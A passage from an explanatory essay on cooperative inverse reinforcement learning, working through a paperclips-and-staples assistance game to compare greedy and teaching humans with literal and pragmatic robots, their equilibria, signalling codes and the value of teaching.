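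Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a task in which the robot has to change too. They start with a human who acts as if she were alone, then work out a literal robot's response to her, a teaching human's response to that robot, and a pragmatic robot's response to the teaching human. They prove that this single round of responses reaches an optimal equilibrium in a class of games where one action can reveal the human's goal completely. No demonstration in the office-supplies game can reveal the goal completely, because θ has infinitely many possible values. The same sequence still reaches an equilibrium there, one step earlier, at the teaching human's response.

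In the block-building example, the human's teaching is not enough by itself. If a literal robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability of more than two thirds, it will complete that shape wherever she puts her next block. She can then get the shape she wants only if the robot interprets her move as one chosen to teach it.

### Informative, costly and best

A demonstration can be informative, a sacrifice, or a best response, and these properties need not occur together. It is informative if it changes the robot's belief about θ. It is a sacrifice if it gives the human less immediate reward than the greedy demonstration would. It is a best response if it gives her the most total reward, given the robot's policy. The mixed demonstration looks like a small sacrifice that the human makes to inform the robot, a description that combines all three properties.

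A demonstration can be informative without the human giving up anything. A human with θ = 0.9 makes two paperclips because she wants them, and the robot correctly concludes that θ is above one half. In the block-building task, a human who wants one of the two shapes can put her block on top or at the side with equal benefit. If she always puts it on top when she wants that shape, the robot can conclude from a block at the side that she wants the other one.

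The most informative policy is not necessarily the best response. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A greedy human's demonstration carries one bit about θ, because it reveals only which half of the range θ is in. With the policy whose boundaries are at 1/3 and 2/3, a demonstration carries 1.58 bits, the most possible when the human chooses among three demonstrations. With the best response, whose boundaries are at 41/92 and 51/92, it carries 1.39 bits.

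Yet the human does worse with the thirds policy than with the best response. At θ = 0.4, she makes one of each under the thirds policy, for a total of 51, when two staples would have given her 55.2. She loses 0.2 on her own items and 4 on the robot's, because 50 of each are worth 50 to her and 90 staples are worth 54. Under the uniform prior, the thirds policy leads her to make one of each a third of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases she would have done better with a greedy demonstration.

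The robot can't use the extra information because, with only three possible outputs, it just needs to know where θ lies relative to 4/9 and 5/9. Learning that θ is above 1/3 doesn't help it choose between making 90 staples and making 50 of each if θ might still be 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly distinguish CIRL from research on optimal teaching, in which the teacher's objective is for the learner to learn efficiently. In CIRL, the human's objective is reward, and the human teaches only as far as this increases it.

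A demonstration can be a best response even if it teaches the robot nothing. Suppose the robot treats one of each as a random mistake and keeps its prior. It will still make 50 of each, so the human with θ = 0.49 still gets a total reward of 51. This is better for her than making two staples, which would have misled the robot.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats the tension between informativeness and utility as the core problem in assistance games, since every human action both earns reward and acts as a signal. This tension is weak in the office-supplies game, because the human loses far more reward by sending the wrong signal than by sending the right one. When the mixed demonstration is a best response, it gives up at most 0.109 of immediate reward, compared with a total reward of 51.

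### From one game to experienced users

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that we should expect experienced users of apprenticeship systems to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning rather than demonstrations that maximize reward". They add that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs, and cite an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

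In the equilibrium, the human maximises the total reward from the robot's items and her own, so "optimized for fast learning" doesn't quite describe her policy. The thirds policy fits that description better, but it is not a best response.

She also departs from greedy behaviour for only 11% of the possible values of θ. For the other 89%, an observer could not tell her from a greedy human. The robot's wrong assumption does no harm here, because a literal robot responds to the teaching human exactly as it should. The example shows that demonstrations may not be greedy, but a different example is needed to show that a designer who assumes they are will lose something.

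The theorem also doesn't show how common such games are. Varying only the number of each good the robot makes when it splits its effort helps show how much the example depends on its numbers. The results for a human who responds to a literal robot are as follows.

| Items of each good when the robot splits | Values of θ at which one of each is best | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or fewer | None, apart from a tie at 0.5 | 0% |
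| 46 | 0.489 to 0.511 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 11% |
| 60 | 0.337 to 0.663 | 33% |
| 67 | 0.261 to 0.739 | 48% |
| 68 or more | None, apart from a tie at 0.5 | 0% |

If the robot can make only 45 or fewer of each, it gains nothing by splitting. If it can make 68 or more of each, a literal robot always splits, because even after seeing two paperclips it expects 90 more to be worth only 67.5. In both cases, greedy behaviour is a best response to a robot that expects it. The counterexample works for every whole number from 46 to 67, but the share of humans who should depart from the greedy demonstration varies across that range from almost none to nearly half. A designer would therefore need to know the details of the task to estimate how often to expect such departures.

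The conclusion about users also assumes they know how the robot will respond. This is easy in the office-supplies game, which has only three responses to remember. A user could discover by trial and error that making one of each gets her 50 of each, without knowing anything about priors or Bayes' rule. This may be why the prediction is limited to experienced users. It is harder to foresee what the robot will infer in larger tasks. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to perform a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

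Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what players can learn by repeating the game when the human's preference may differ from round to round. In their method, the human changes her policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly to her current policy. They prove that the two can approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. These results make it more plausible that experience could lead to good teaching, but they don't show that it does in people, because the human's algorithm plans policies for both players and then carries out her part.

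When Filan (2021) later asked Hadfield-Menell in an interview how to think about equilibrium analysis in CIRL, he answered "Carefully." He thought it was mainly useful for finding the limits of what people can communicate about their goals, but he also thought that people move towards best responses to the systems they use. He said that some people he knew avoided clicking on things because the recommender system would then show them more of the same, and that he could give robots better information because he knew which mistakes their inference was likely to make. The clicking example has the same structure as the case of θ = 0.49, since the user gives up something she would enjoy now to improve what she gets later. But both examples are anecdotes, and the second is about an expert who builds such robots.

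*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) provides more systematic evidence about recommender systems, from an online experiment and a survey. Participants, including groups often thought to be naive, such as older people, changed their behaviour when they believed that this would get them better recommendations. About 47% clearly reported doing this on the platforms they normally use, 28% said they did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. This supports the prediction that many users will act differently when a system is learning from them. It is weaker evidence that they will teach, because some participants changed their behaviour to hide information from the algorithm. The human in a CIRL game has little reason to hide information, since the robot's only aim is to earn reward for her.

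## What each teaching strategy earns

At θ = 0.49, a human facing a literal robot gains 4.08 by making one of each instead of two staples. At most values of θ, she gains nothing by teaching because the greedy demonstration is already optimal. The overall value of teaching is therefore the average gain across all values of θ, which are equally likely under the prior.

The robot copies her on a larger scale, so her total is 92θ after two paperclips, 92(1 − θ) after two staples and 51 after one of each. The game is symmetric around θ = 0.5, so it is enough to integrate over the upper half of the range and double the result. For the greedy human, this gives

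2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 1/2 to 1) = 92 × (1 − 1/4) = 69.

The teaching human makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which has probability 10/92. Her average is

2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 51/92 to 1) + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 69.27.

Two benchmarks put these figures in context. The lower one is a robot that ignores the demonstration and always makes 50 of each. The upper one is a robot that already knows θ, so it always makes the best of its three outputs. The human has no reason to teach this robot, so she is greedy. Regret is the reward lost compared with the upper benchmark.

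| What the human and the robot do | Calculation | Average total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy human; the robot always makes 50 of each | 50 + 2 × ∫ 2θ dθ (from 1/2 to 1) | 51.50 | 17.78 |
| Human mixes between 1/3 and 2/3; the robot copies | 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 2/3 to 1) + 51 × 1/3 | 68.11 | 1.17 |
| Greedy human; the robot copies | 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 1/2 to 1) | 69.00 | 0.28 |
| Teaching human; the robot copies | 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 51/92 to 1) + 51 × 10/92 | 69.27 | 0.01 |
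| Greedy human; the robot knows θ | 1.5 + 2 × ∫ 90θ dθ (from 5/9 to 1) + 50 × 1/9 | 69.28 | 0 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the robot watching the human at all. A robot that copies a greedy human earns 17.50 more than one that ignores her, out of a possible 17.78. Teaching adds another 25/92, or about 0.27, which is 98% of the gain still available after the greedy demonstration. If a paperclip and a staple together are worth a dollar, as in Russell's version, teaching gains her 27 cents on $69.

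### Who gains from teaching

The gain is uneven. The 89% of humans with θ outside the middle range gain nothing, while the other 11% gain 2.5 on average, about 5% of what they would otherwise have received. Average reward rises by only 0.4%, so a designer who looked only at that figure might conclude that nobody had much to gain.

Teaching still falls 0.006 short of the best possible total, nearly all of it because the human gives up reward on her own two items. In their navigation experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure regret by the robot's performance alone, as the reward it loses compared with a robot that knows the true reward. By that measure, teaching reduces regret in the office-supplies game from 0.278 to about 0.0001.

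The thirds policy earns 0.89 less than the greedy demonstration, so a human who makes one of each too often does worse than one who never teaches. She gains the same 0.27 when θ is in the middle range, but loses 1.16 by also making one of each when θ is further from one half.

The benefit of mixing falls linearly as θ moves away from one half, from 5 at θ = 0.5 to zero at 51/92 and −5 at 56/92. A human who mixes over twice the ideal range, from 36/92 to 56/92, therefore does no better on average than one who is always greedy. With smaller errors, she keeps most of the gain. Mixing between 0.42 and 0.58 still gains her 0.21 on average, and mixing only between 0.48 and 0.52 gains her 0.16. This matters for the prediction about experienced users, since few of them will work out that they should switch at 41/92.

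### A formula for other robots

Now let the robot make *N* of one good or *M* of each. The human's total is (*N* + 2)θ if she makes two paperclips and *M* + 1 if she makes one of each. The two are equal at

θ = (*M* + 1)/(*N* + 2),

which is the upper boundary of the range in which she should mix. The lower boundary is equally far below one half. At θ = 0.5, she gains *M* − *N*/2 by mixing, and this falls by *N* + 2 for each unit that θ moves away. The average gain is the area of the two triangles that these lines form:

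gain over greedy = (*N* + 2) × ((*M* + 1)/(*N* + 2) − 1/2)² = (*M* − *N*/2)²/(*N* + 2).

The formula holds only when *M* is between *N*/2 and 3*N*/4. Outside that range, the human's best response to a literal robot is to be greedy.

Suppose the robot can make 60 of each instead of 50, which puts the upper boundary at 61/92. The human's average total rises from 69 to 71.45. The gain of 2.45 is nine times the gain with 50 of each, because three times as many humans benefit and each of them gains three times as much on average.

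A robot that knows θ would earn 71.50 here, so teaching again recovers 98% of what the greedy demonstration loses. A robot that knows θ earns (*M* − *N*/2)²/*N* more than one that sees a greedy demonstration, so the share that teaching recovers is *N*/(*N* + 2) for any *M*, or 90/92 when *N* = 90.

At *M* = 68, where the literal robot always splits, a greedy human receives 69.50 on average and can't do better by changing only her own policy. But if she makes one of each item when θ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot is pragmatic, two paperclips imply an average θ of 0.875. The robot's 90 paperclips are then worth 78.75 on average, compared with 68 for splitting, so it makes paperclips. The average total rises to 74.75, compared with 74.88 for a robot that knows θ. The gain is about the same as at *M* = 67, but both players have to change their policies to get it.

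### When the robot already expects near-indifference

A narrow prior has the same effect even when splitting yields 50 of each item. If θ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the literal robot always splits. A greedy human then receives a reward of 50 from the robot's items and an average of 1.10 from her own two, for a total of 51.10.

When the human teaches and the robot is pragmatic, the boundaries are again 41/92 and 51/92. She makes one of each good 54% of the time, for a total reward of 51. Otherwise she makes two of the good she prefers and the robot makes 90 more, for an average reward of 53.10. Her overall average is 51.96, compared with 51.99 if the robot knew θ.

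The prior also changes who benefits. Under the uniform prior from 0 to 1, the gain goes to humans near indifference, who would otherwise have received 90 of one good. Under the narrow prior, these humans would have received 50 of each anyway, and they now have to make one of each to ask for it, which lowers their total by up to 0.11. The gain goes instead to humans with a clearer preference. At θ = 0.6, for example, the total rises from 51.20 to 55.20.

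Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise a related benefit, control. In the class of games they study, a pragmatic robot lets the human obtain any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed at the start. They call such a robot corrigible, meaning the human can correct it. Under the narrow prior, a human with θ = 0.6 cannot get 90 paperclips from a literal robot but can from a pragmatic one. The averages reflect this benefit only as the 4 units of reward it brings her.

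The value of teaching doesn't keep rising as the prior narrows.

| Range of θ under the prior | Greedy human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot | Robot that knows θ | Gain from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 69.00 | 69.27 | 69.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 55.20 | 55.88 | 55.89 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 51.10 | 51.96 | 51.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.43 to 0.57 | 51.07 | 51.16 | 51.20 | 0.09 |

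The gain peaks at about 1.22, when the prior runs from 0.39 to 0.61. At that width, a literal robot is about to start ignoring the demonstration. With a wider prior, fewer humans are near indifference, so fewer can gain from mixing. With a narrower prior, 50 of each is nearly the best output for every human, so the robot has little left to learn. Once the prior is narrower than about 0.436 to 0.564, the small loss from making one of each outweighs the benefit, and the pair does better if the human is greedy and the robot always splits.

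### What limits the value of teaching

The benefit of teaching depends partly on how many different things the robot can do. If it could make only 90 paperclips or 90 staples, it would need to know only which good the human prefers. A greedy demonstration already shows this, so teaching would add nothing.

Economists have a general version of this result for a sender who designs a signal to influence a receiver's choice. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), a set of lecture notes, explains that an optimal signal needs no more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender can merge them without changing the outcome, because the action that was best after each message is still best after the merged one.

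If the robot has many possible outputs, the limit on reward can instead be that the human has only three possible demonstrations. Suppose the robot can make any *p* paperclips and *q* staples with *p*² + *q*² = 90², such as 90 of one good or about 64 of each. After a greedy demonstration of two paperclips, a literal robot would make about 85 paperclips and 28 staples. The average total reward would be 72.65 with a greedy human and a literal robot, 73.68 with a pragmatic robot and a human who taught as well as the three options allow, and 74.55 with a robot that knew θ. Teaching would gain only 54% of the reward that knowing θ would add, because three possible demonstrations are too few to identify the best of so many mixtures.

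However, more possible outputs don't necessarily make teaching more valuable. If this robot could make only 90 of one good or the even split, teaching would add 3.78 instead of 1.03. The in-between mixtures let the robot hedge after a greedy demonstration, so teaching adds less.

The gain from teaching also depends on how much the human sacrifices to demonstrate. If she could make 90 of one good or 45 of each, instead of just two items, she would sacrifice much more by mixing. Teaching would then recover half of the value lost with the greedy demonstration, instead of 98%, and the average gain would fall from 0.27 to 0.14.

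By contrast, raising the stakes after the demonstration increases the gain from teaching, but not as a share of what the pair earns. If the robot makes ten batches after a single demonstration, producing 900 of one good or 500 of each, the gain rises to 2.77. The greedy total also rises, to 676.50, so the gain is still only about 0.4% of the total.

### Tasks in which greedy behaviour reveals little

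Teaching adds so little in the office-supplies game mainly because greedy behaviour is already informative. Two cooking games show what happens when it isn't. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a human and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the human knows which meal she wants. At each step, each prepares one ingredient or nothing. They receive a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

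In the simplest example, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A greedy human picks her first ingredient at random from those her dish needs. If she wants soup, she starts with bread or meat two times out of three. When she does, the robot, having started from even odds, will put the probability of a sandwich at 60%.

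A teaching human prepares tomatoes first if she wants soup and waits a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be a poor choice if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. When Malik and colleagues varied the number of recipes in games with three ingredients, the teaching pair always made the right meal, while the greedy pair failed up to half the time.

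This gain is much larger than in the office-supplies game, for two reasons. The greedy cook chooses among equally good ingredients, so she can pick the most informative one without giving anything up. And if the robot guesses wrong, it loses the whole reward. In the office-supplies game, a robot that copies a greedy human already makes the best output for 89% of the values of θ, and when it doesn't, the loss is at most 5 out of 50.

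*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solves a similar cooking game with four recipes and also varies how carefully the human chooses. The figures are the proportions of meals that come out right.

| Human's rationality parameter β | Greedy human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
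| No limit | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes the largest difference when the human is fairly careful but not perfect. At β = 5, the teaching pair succeeds more than twice as often as the greedy pair, and does much better than a greedy pair whose human is perfectly rational. At β = 1, the human's choices are so noisy that neither approach works well. These are computed solutions for simulated humans, so they measure how much teaching would help people who behaved like the model.

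Noise also has a large effect in the office-supplies game. At β = 1, a noisy greedy human with a robot that copies her earns 56.8 on average, compared with 69 for a perfectly greedy human. A noisy teaching human with the same β earns about 69.2, so the gain from teaching is 12.4, compared with 0.27 without noise.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the human making fewer mistakes rather than sending better signals. The greedy human considers only her own two items. Choosing the wrong ones lowers her total by at most 2, so she often chooses wrongly, and the robot then repeats the mistake on a scale of 90. The teaching human considers the combined totals, which differ by up to 92, so with the same β she almost never makes a serious mistake. Most of the time she makes the same two items as a perfectly greedy human would. The result therefore assumes that a person with a given β becomes far more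 careful when more is at stake. If her error rate stayed the same whatever the stakes, most of the 12.4 would disappear.

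## What happens when human and robot interpret a demonstration differently

The totals so far assume that the human and the robot interpret each demonstration the same way. When the human makes two staples, she expects the robot to make 90 more, and it does. The rules of the game do not fix this meaning. The reverse convention, in which making two staples is a request for 90 paperclips, is also an equilibrium, and there are others.

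### Six codes of nearly equal value

A code assigns a different one of the robot's three outputs to each of the human's three demonstrations. There are six such codes, and under the uniform prior each one is an equilibrium if the human chooses her boundaries to suit it. In the reversed code, two staples bring her a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90θ, or 2 + 88θ, and her boundaries are at 39/88 and 49/88. Her average total is

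2 × ∫ (2 + 88θ) dθ (from 49/88 to 1) + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 68.28.

The same method gives the totals for the other codes.

| Two staples ask for | One of each asks for | Two paperclips ask for | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 69.27 |
| 50 of each | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 69.03 |
| 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 69.03 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each | 68.53 |
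| 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 68.53 |
| 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | 68.28 |

The totals are close because the robot makes almost the same things under every code. Only the human's own two items differ much. Under the reversed code, she has to make two of the good she likes less to get 90 of the other, which leaves her 0.99 worse off on average than under the natural code.

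Disagreeing about the code costs far more than sharing a clumsy one. Suppose the human uses the natural code and the robot the reversed one. A human with θ = 0.1 makes two staples, worth 1.80 to her, and receives 90 paperclips, worth 9. Her total is 10.80 instead of 82.80. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is

2 × ∫ (2 + 88θ) dθ (from 0 to 41/92) + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 24.80.

If the human uses the reversed code and the robot the natural one, the total is 23.87, compared with 51.50 for a robot that ignores a greedy human. The mistaken robot does almost as much damage as one that always makes whatever the human values least. Its items are worth 23.3 to her on average, compared with 22.5.

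A robot that isn't sure which of these two codes the human is using should therefore copy her only if it is at least 60% sure that she uses the natural code. If it isn't at least 60% sure of either the natural or the reversed code, it should make 50 of each whatever she does.

Experience might not resolve the disagreement. Suppose the human and robot play repeatedly, with a new θ each time, and learn each other's policies. If both then switch to a best response at the same time, the human adopts the reversed code and the robot adopts the natural one, so they still disagree. If only one switches, they agree at once. This is an argument for the kind of learning that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose, in which the human rarely changes her policy and the robot adapts quickly.

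### Why a meaningless demonstration is not stable

In economics, a message is cheap talk if it affects rewards only through the listener's response. Cheap-talk games always have an equilibrium without communication, in which the speaker chooses her messages at random and the listener ignores them. Even if they share a reward, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because random messages carry no information and ignored messages have no effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses an assistance game as a signalling game with cheap talk, in which the human is the sender and the assistant is a receiver that tries to maximise her utility.

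The office-supplies game is different because the human keeps what she makes. If the robot ignores her, her best response is to be greedy, and the robot would then do better by copying her. The robot therefore does not ignore her in any equilibrium under the uniform prior.

This argument would work even if her two items were worth a hundredth as much, since she would still prefer one pair to another. If they were worth nothing, the demonstration would be cheap talk. The human and robot could then get stuck at an average of 50, with the human choosing at random and the robot always splitting. Each of the six codes would earn 67.78, so the natural code's only advantage would be that it is easier to guess.

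However, the human's items are not valuable enough to rule out the reversed code. If she could make *h* items of one good or *h*/2 of each, the reversed code would remain an equilibrium until *h* reached 80.

Hadfield-Menell finds a similar problem in a game where the human is still learning what she likes. Each round, the robot picks one of several options, and only the human sees whether it succeeded. She then suggests an option for the next round. If she repeats the robot's last choice after a success and names a different one after a failure, the robot can infer the result from her suggestion. The opposite rule is just as informative. But if the robot assumes the wrong rule, it treats failures as successes and can end up minimising her reward.

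In two variants of that game, the human's choices count as real moves rather than suggestions. She therefore loses reward by repeating a failed choice, and Hadfield-Menell argues that this rules out the perverse outcome. Comparison with the office-supplies game suggests that whether it does depends on how much her moves are worth relative to the robot's.

### Equilibria that fall short of the best

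Hadfield-Menell proves in Theorem 15 of his thesis that an equilibrium in a CIRL game can give the human and robot less reward than they could get together. His proof uses a map with grass, dirt, a target and lava. The human demonstrates a route on a version of the map without lava, and the robot later has to choose between a version with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to enjoy lava or to dislike it by the same amount, and this doesn't affect how she values the other terrain.

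Several routes are equally good for her. If she picks one of them at random, the robot learns nothing about whether she likes lava and has to guess which map to choose. But if both understand one route to mean that she likes lava and another to mean that she dislikes it, the robot can always choose the right map, without making her route any worse. Both pairs of policies are equilibria, since neither player can do better by changing policy alone, but the second pair earns more reward.

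The choice of route here is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the payoff, which is why the equilibrium without communication exists. The office-supplies game also proves the theorem, because the reversed code is an equilibrium and earns 0.99 less than the natural code.

Fisac and colleagues describe a case in which a human presses a blue or a red button and the robot picks up a blue or a red object. It seems natural for the blue button to mean the blue object, though the opposite convention works equally well if both players expect it. The researchers suggest that people usually settle such cases by converging on a focal point, an option that stands out from the others, and that robot designers will probably have to take this into account.

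In the office-supplies game, the greedy human provides a focal point. If the robot starts from what she would make if nobody were watching, it arrives at the natural code, and best responses from there never lead to the reversed code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the greedy human in the same way to settle which block placement stands for which shape.

In larger games, a designer may not be able to find the best equilibrium. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that computing it is intractable in general, even when the players share a reward. Even if a designer can compute it, the human may not follow her part of it. Fisac and colleagues point out that earlier methods for solving CIRL games assume that the two players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. Proving that two players who learn from experience converge on an equilibrium would not be enough either,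 because they could converge on a poor one.

### A robot that can make 70 of each

Few people would adopt the reversed code by accident, but a pair can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium by behaving in the most obvious way. Suppose the robot can make 70 of each good when it splits its effort, instead of 50. It should then make 90 paperclips only if its posterior mean is above 7/9 (about 0.778). A literal robot's posterior mean never goes above 0.75, so it always splits its effort, as it does with 68 of each, and the human's best response is to be greedy. The two players will never leave this equilibrium if each only ever switches to a best response.

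They could do better if both changed their policies. Suppose she makes two paperclips only when θ is above 71/92 (about 0.772), two staples only when it is below 21/92 (about 0.228), and one of each in between. A pragmatic robot then infers from two paperclips that θ is 0.886 on average, so it makes 90 more paperclips. These two policies are also in equilibrium. The average totals for the four possible pairs of policies are as follows.

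| | Literal robot (always makes 70 of each) | Pragmatic robot (copies her) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy human | 71.50 | 69.00 |
| Teaching human | 71.35 | 75.79 |

A robot that knew θ would earn 75.94 with a greedy human, so the pair in the bottom right corner could earn little more.

When a human teaches a literal robot, the mismatch does little harm. The robot makes 70 of each item, as it would have done anyway, and she loses only what she gives up on her own two items, an average of 0.15. The loss is larger when a greedy human is paired with a pragmatic robot, because the robot reads too much into her demonstration. At θ = 0.55, she makes two paperclips because she slightly prefers them, and the robot makes 90 more. The 92 paperclips are worth 50.60 to her, while her total with a literal robot would have been 71.10. The robot's mistake helps humans with strong preferences, by as much as 20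 when θ is 0 or 1, but they are in the minority, and the average loss is 2.50.

To get from 71.50 to 75.79, one player has to accept a loss until the other responds. The human would lose only 0.15 per game by teaching a robot that doesn't yet respond, while the robot would lose 2.50 per game by copying a human who isn't yet teaching. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues observe that, when players share a reward, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when either player commits to a policy first and the other responds. A human who understood the game could therefore lead the robot to the better equilibrium by teaching persistently, provided the robot eventually responded.

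Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a different solution. Their teaching human imagines a literal robot that makes mistakes, more often when they do little harm. Any change in the robot's belief then changes the probability of each output, so the human has a reason to care what it believes. They warn that this influence might vanish if she imagined a robot that always gave its best response.

In the 70-of-each game, the method works only if the imagined robot is noisy enough. After two paperclips, a literal robot expects 90 more to be worth 67.5 and 70 of each to be worth 70. If its rationality parameter is 1, it makes 90 paperclips about 7.6% of the time. The human then prefers to make one of each whenever θ is between 0.285 and 0.715. A pragmatic robot that expects this will copy her, and the pair can reach the better equilibrium from there.

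If the imagined robot's parameter is above about 2.1, it makes the 90 paperclips less than once in 180 times. The human then makes one of each over such a narrow range that the robot still isn't justified in making 90 more paperclips when it sees two, and the pair's behavior doesn't change. This can't happen in the block-building game. The human gives up nothing by teaching there, so a perfectly rational human will use even the slightest influence she has.

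### Which assumption is safer

A robot's designer may not know whether its users will try to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it does less harm to assume wrongly that they will or to assume wrongly that they won't. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is allowed, a greedy human, who isn't trying to teach, is equally likely to take either route, whereas a teaching human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

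Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two thirds, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. If each robot is wrong about the human, the literal robot is less confident than it should be that the grass is forbidden, and the pragmatic robot is more confident than it should be.

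Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four possible pairs. Let *H*₀ be the greedy human, *H*₁ the teaching human, *R*₀ the literal robot and *R*₁ the pragmatic robot, and let *U* be the average reward of a pair. Then, in any game with a shared reward,

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁).

The outer two inequalities follow from the definition of a best response, because each robot earns the most it can with the human it expects. The middle one follows from assuming that the human does at least as well with a literal robot by teaching as by being greedy. This is weaker than assuming that she gives a best response, and it allows her to make many kinds of mistakes. The ranking implies that a literal robot with a teaching human earns at least as much as a pragmatic robot with a greedy human.

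In the original office-supplies game, both robots copy the human, so the four totals are 69.27, 69.27, 69 and 69. The theorem holds, but the robot's assumption makes no difference. In the 70-of-each game, the assumption makes a large difference, but the theorem's premise about the human fails because teaching a literal robot earns 71.35, less than the 71.50 earned by being greedy. The literal robot is still the safer choice, since 71.35 is more than 69, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

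The same thing happens for any prior that is symmetric around one half. If a literal robot copies the human, so does a pragmatic one. They act differently only when the literal robot makes the same thing whatever the human demonstrates, and then teaching it can only leave her worse off. The premise therefore fails in every version of the game where the robot's assumption affects what it does.

The conclusion can also fail when the premise doesn't hold. Suppose the human can make 90 of one good or 45 of each, and the robot can make 90 of one good or 68 of each. A literal robot always splits, so a human who tries to teach it gives up much of her own output without changing what the robot does, and the average total is 134.03. A greedy human with a pragmatic robot gets 135, so in this game it is slightly safer to assume that the human is teaching.

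### A test on demonstrations by people

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues with 60 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

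One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a second person would use their demonstration in a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The robots then guessed the reward function from each demonstration.

The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was surprising because the pragmatic robot's model of teaching came from cognitive science and its parameters had been chosen to match these demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who behaved like the model, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot, as expected.

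Milli and Dragan's explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The greedy model fit 89.7% of the people in the first group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When they simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were greedy, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

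In another model, each person switches between teaching and greedy moves. An even mixture of the two fitted the group best, and the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time with humans simulated this way. Its accuracy fell to 90% when the simulation used a separate mixture for each person.

This explains only part of the result. A pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the mixtures didn't capture. Milli and Dragan regard these unknown departures as the best reason to prefer a literal robot.

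The pragmatic robot was no more accurate with the mixture model, even though that model described people better. Milli and Dragan show that a better model of behaviour can even make a robot worse at inferring goals. In their example, they compare two models on nine observations. One model gives the observed behaviour a higher probability, but a robot that uses it to infer the goals gives the true goals a probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% using the other model. A model can fit behaviour much better by improving its predictions in cases where the behaviour already identifies the goal, which doesn't help the robot with the ambiguous cases.

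The experiment measured how often the robot guessed the reward function exactly. This is a stricter test than the office-supplies game, where a robot can be quite wrong about θ and still make the right things. In addition, the participants were teaching a person and may not have known how a robot would interpret their demonstrations.

### What the safer assumption gives up

The theorem compares only the two mistakes, so it doesn't determine which robot a designer should choose. That also depends on how much each robot gains when its assumption is right and how often that happens. In the 70-of-each game, a pragmatic robot earns 2.50 less than a literal one if the human is greedy and 4.44 more if she teaches, so it is the better choice on average if more than about 36% of humans teach. If 70% taught, as the model fits suggest for the teaching group in the experiment, a pragmatic robot would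 earn 73.76 on average and a literal one 71.40.

A designer who cares most about the worst case should still choose the literal robot, which earns at least 71.35 on average, whereas the pragmatic robot can fall to 69. But the literal robot earns at most 71.50, so a designer who chooses it gives up the largest gain in the table.

The comparison also changes if people adapt to their robot. A greedy human with a pragmatic robot has a strong reason to start teaching, because teaching raises her average total from 69 to 75.79. A teaching human with a literal robot has a weak reason to stop, because stopping raises her average total from 71.35 to 71.50. If the robot's policy stays fixed and the human learns, the pair reaches the better equilibrium with a pragmatic robot and the worse one with a literal robot.

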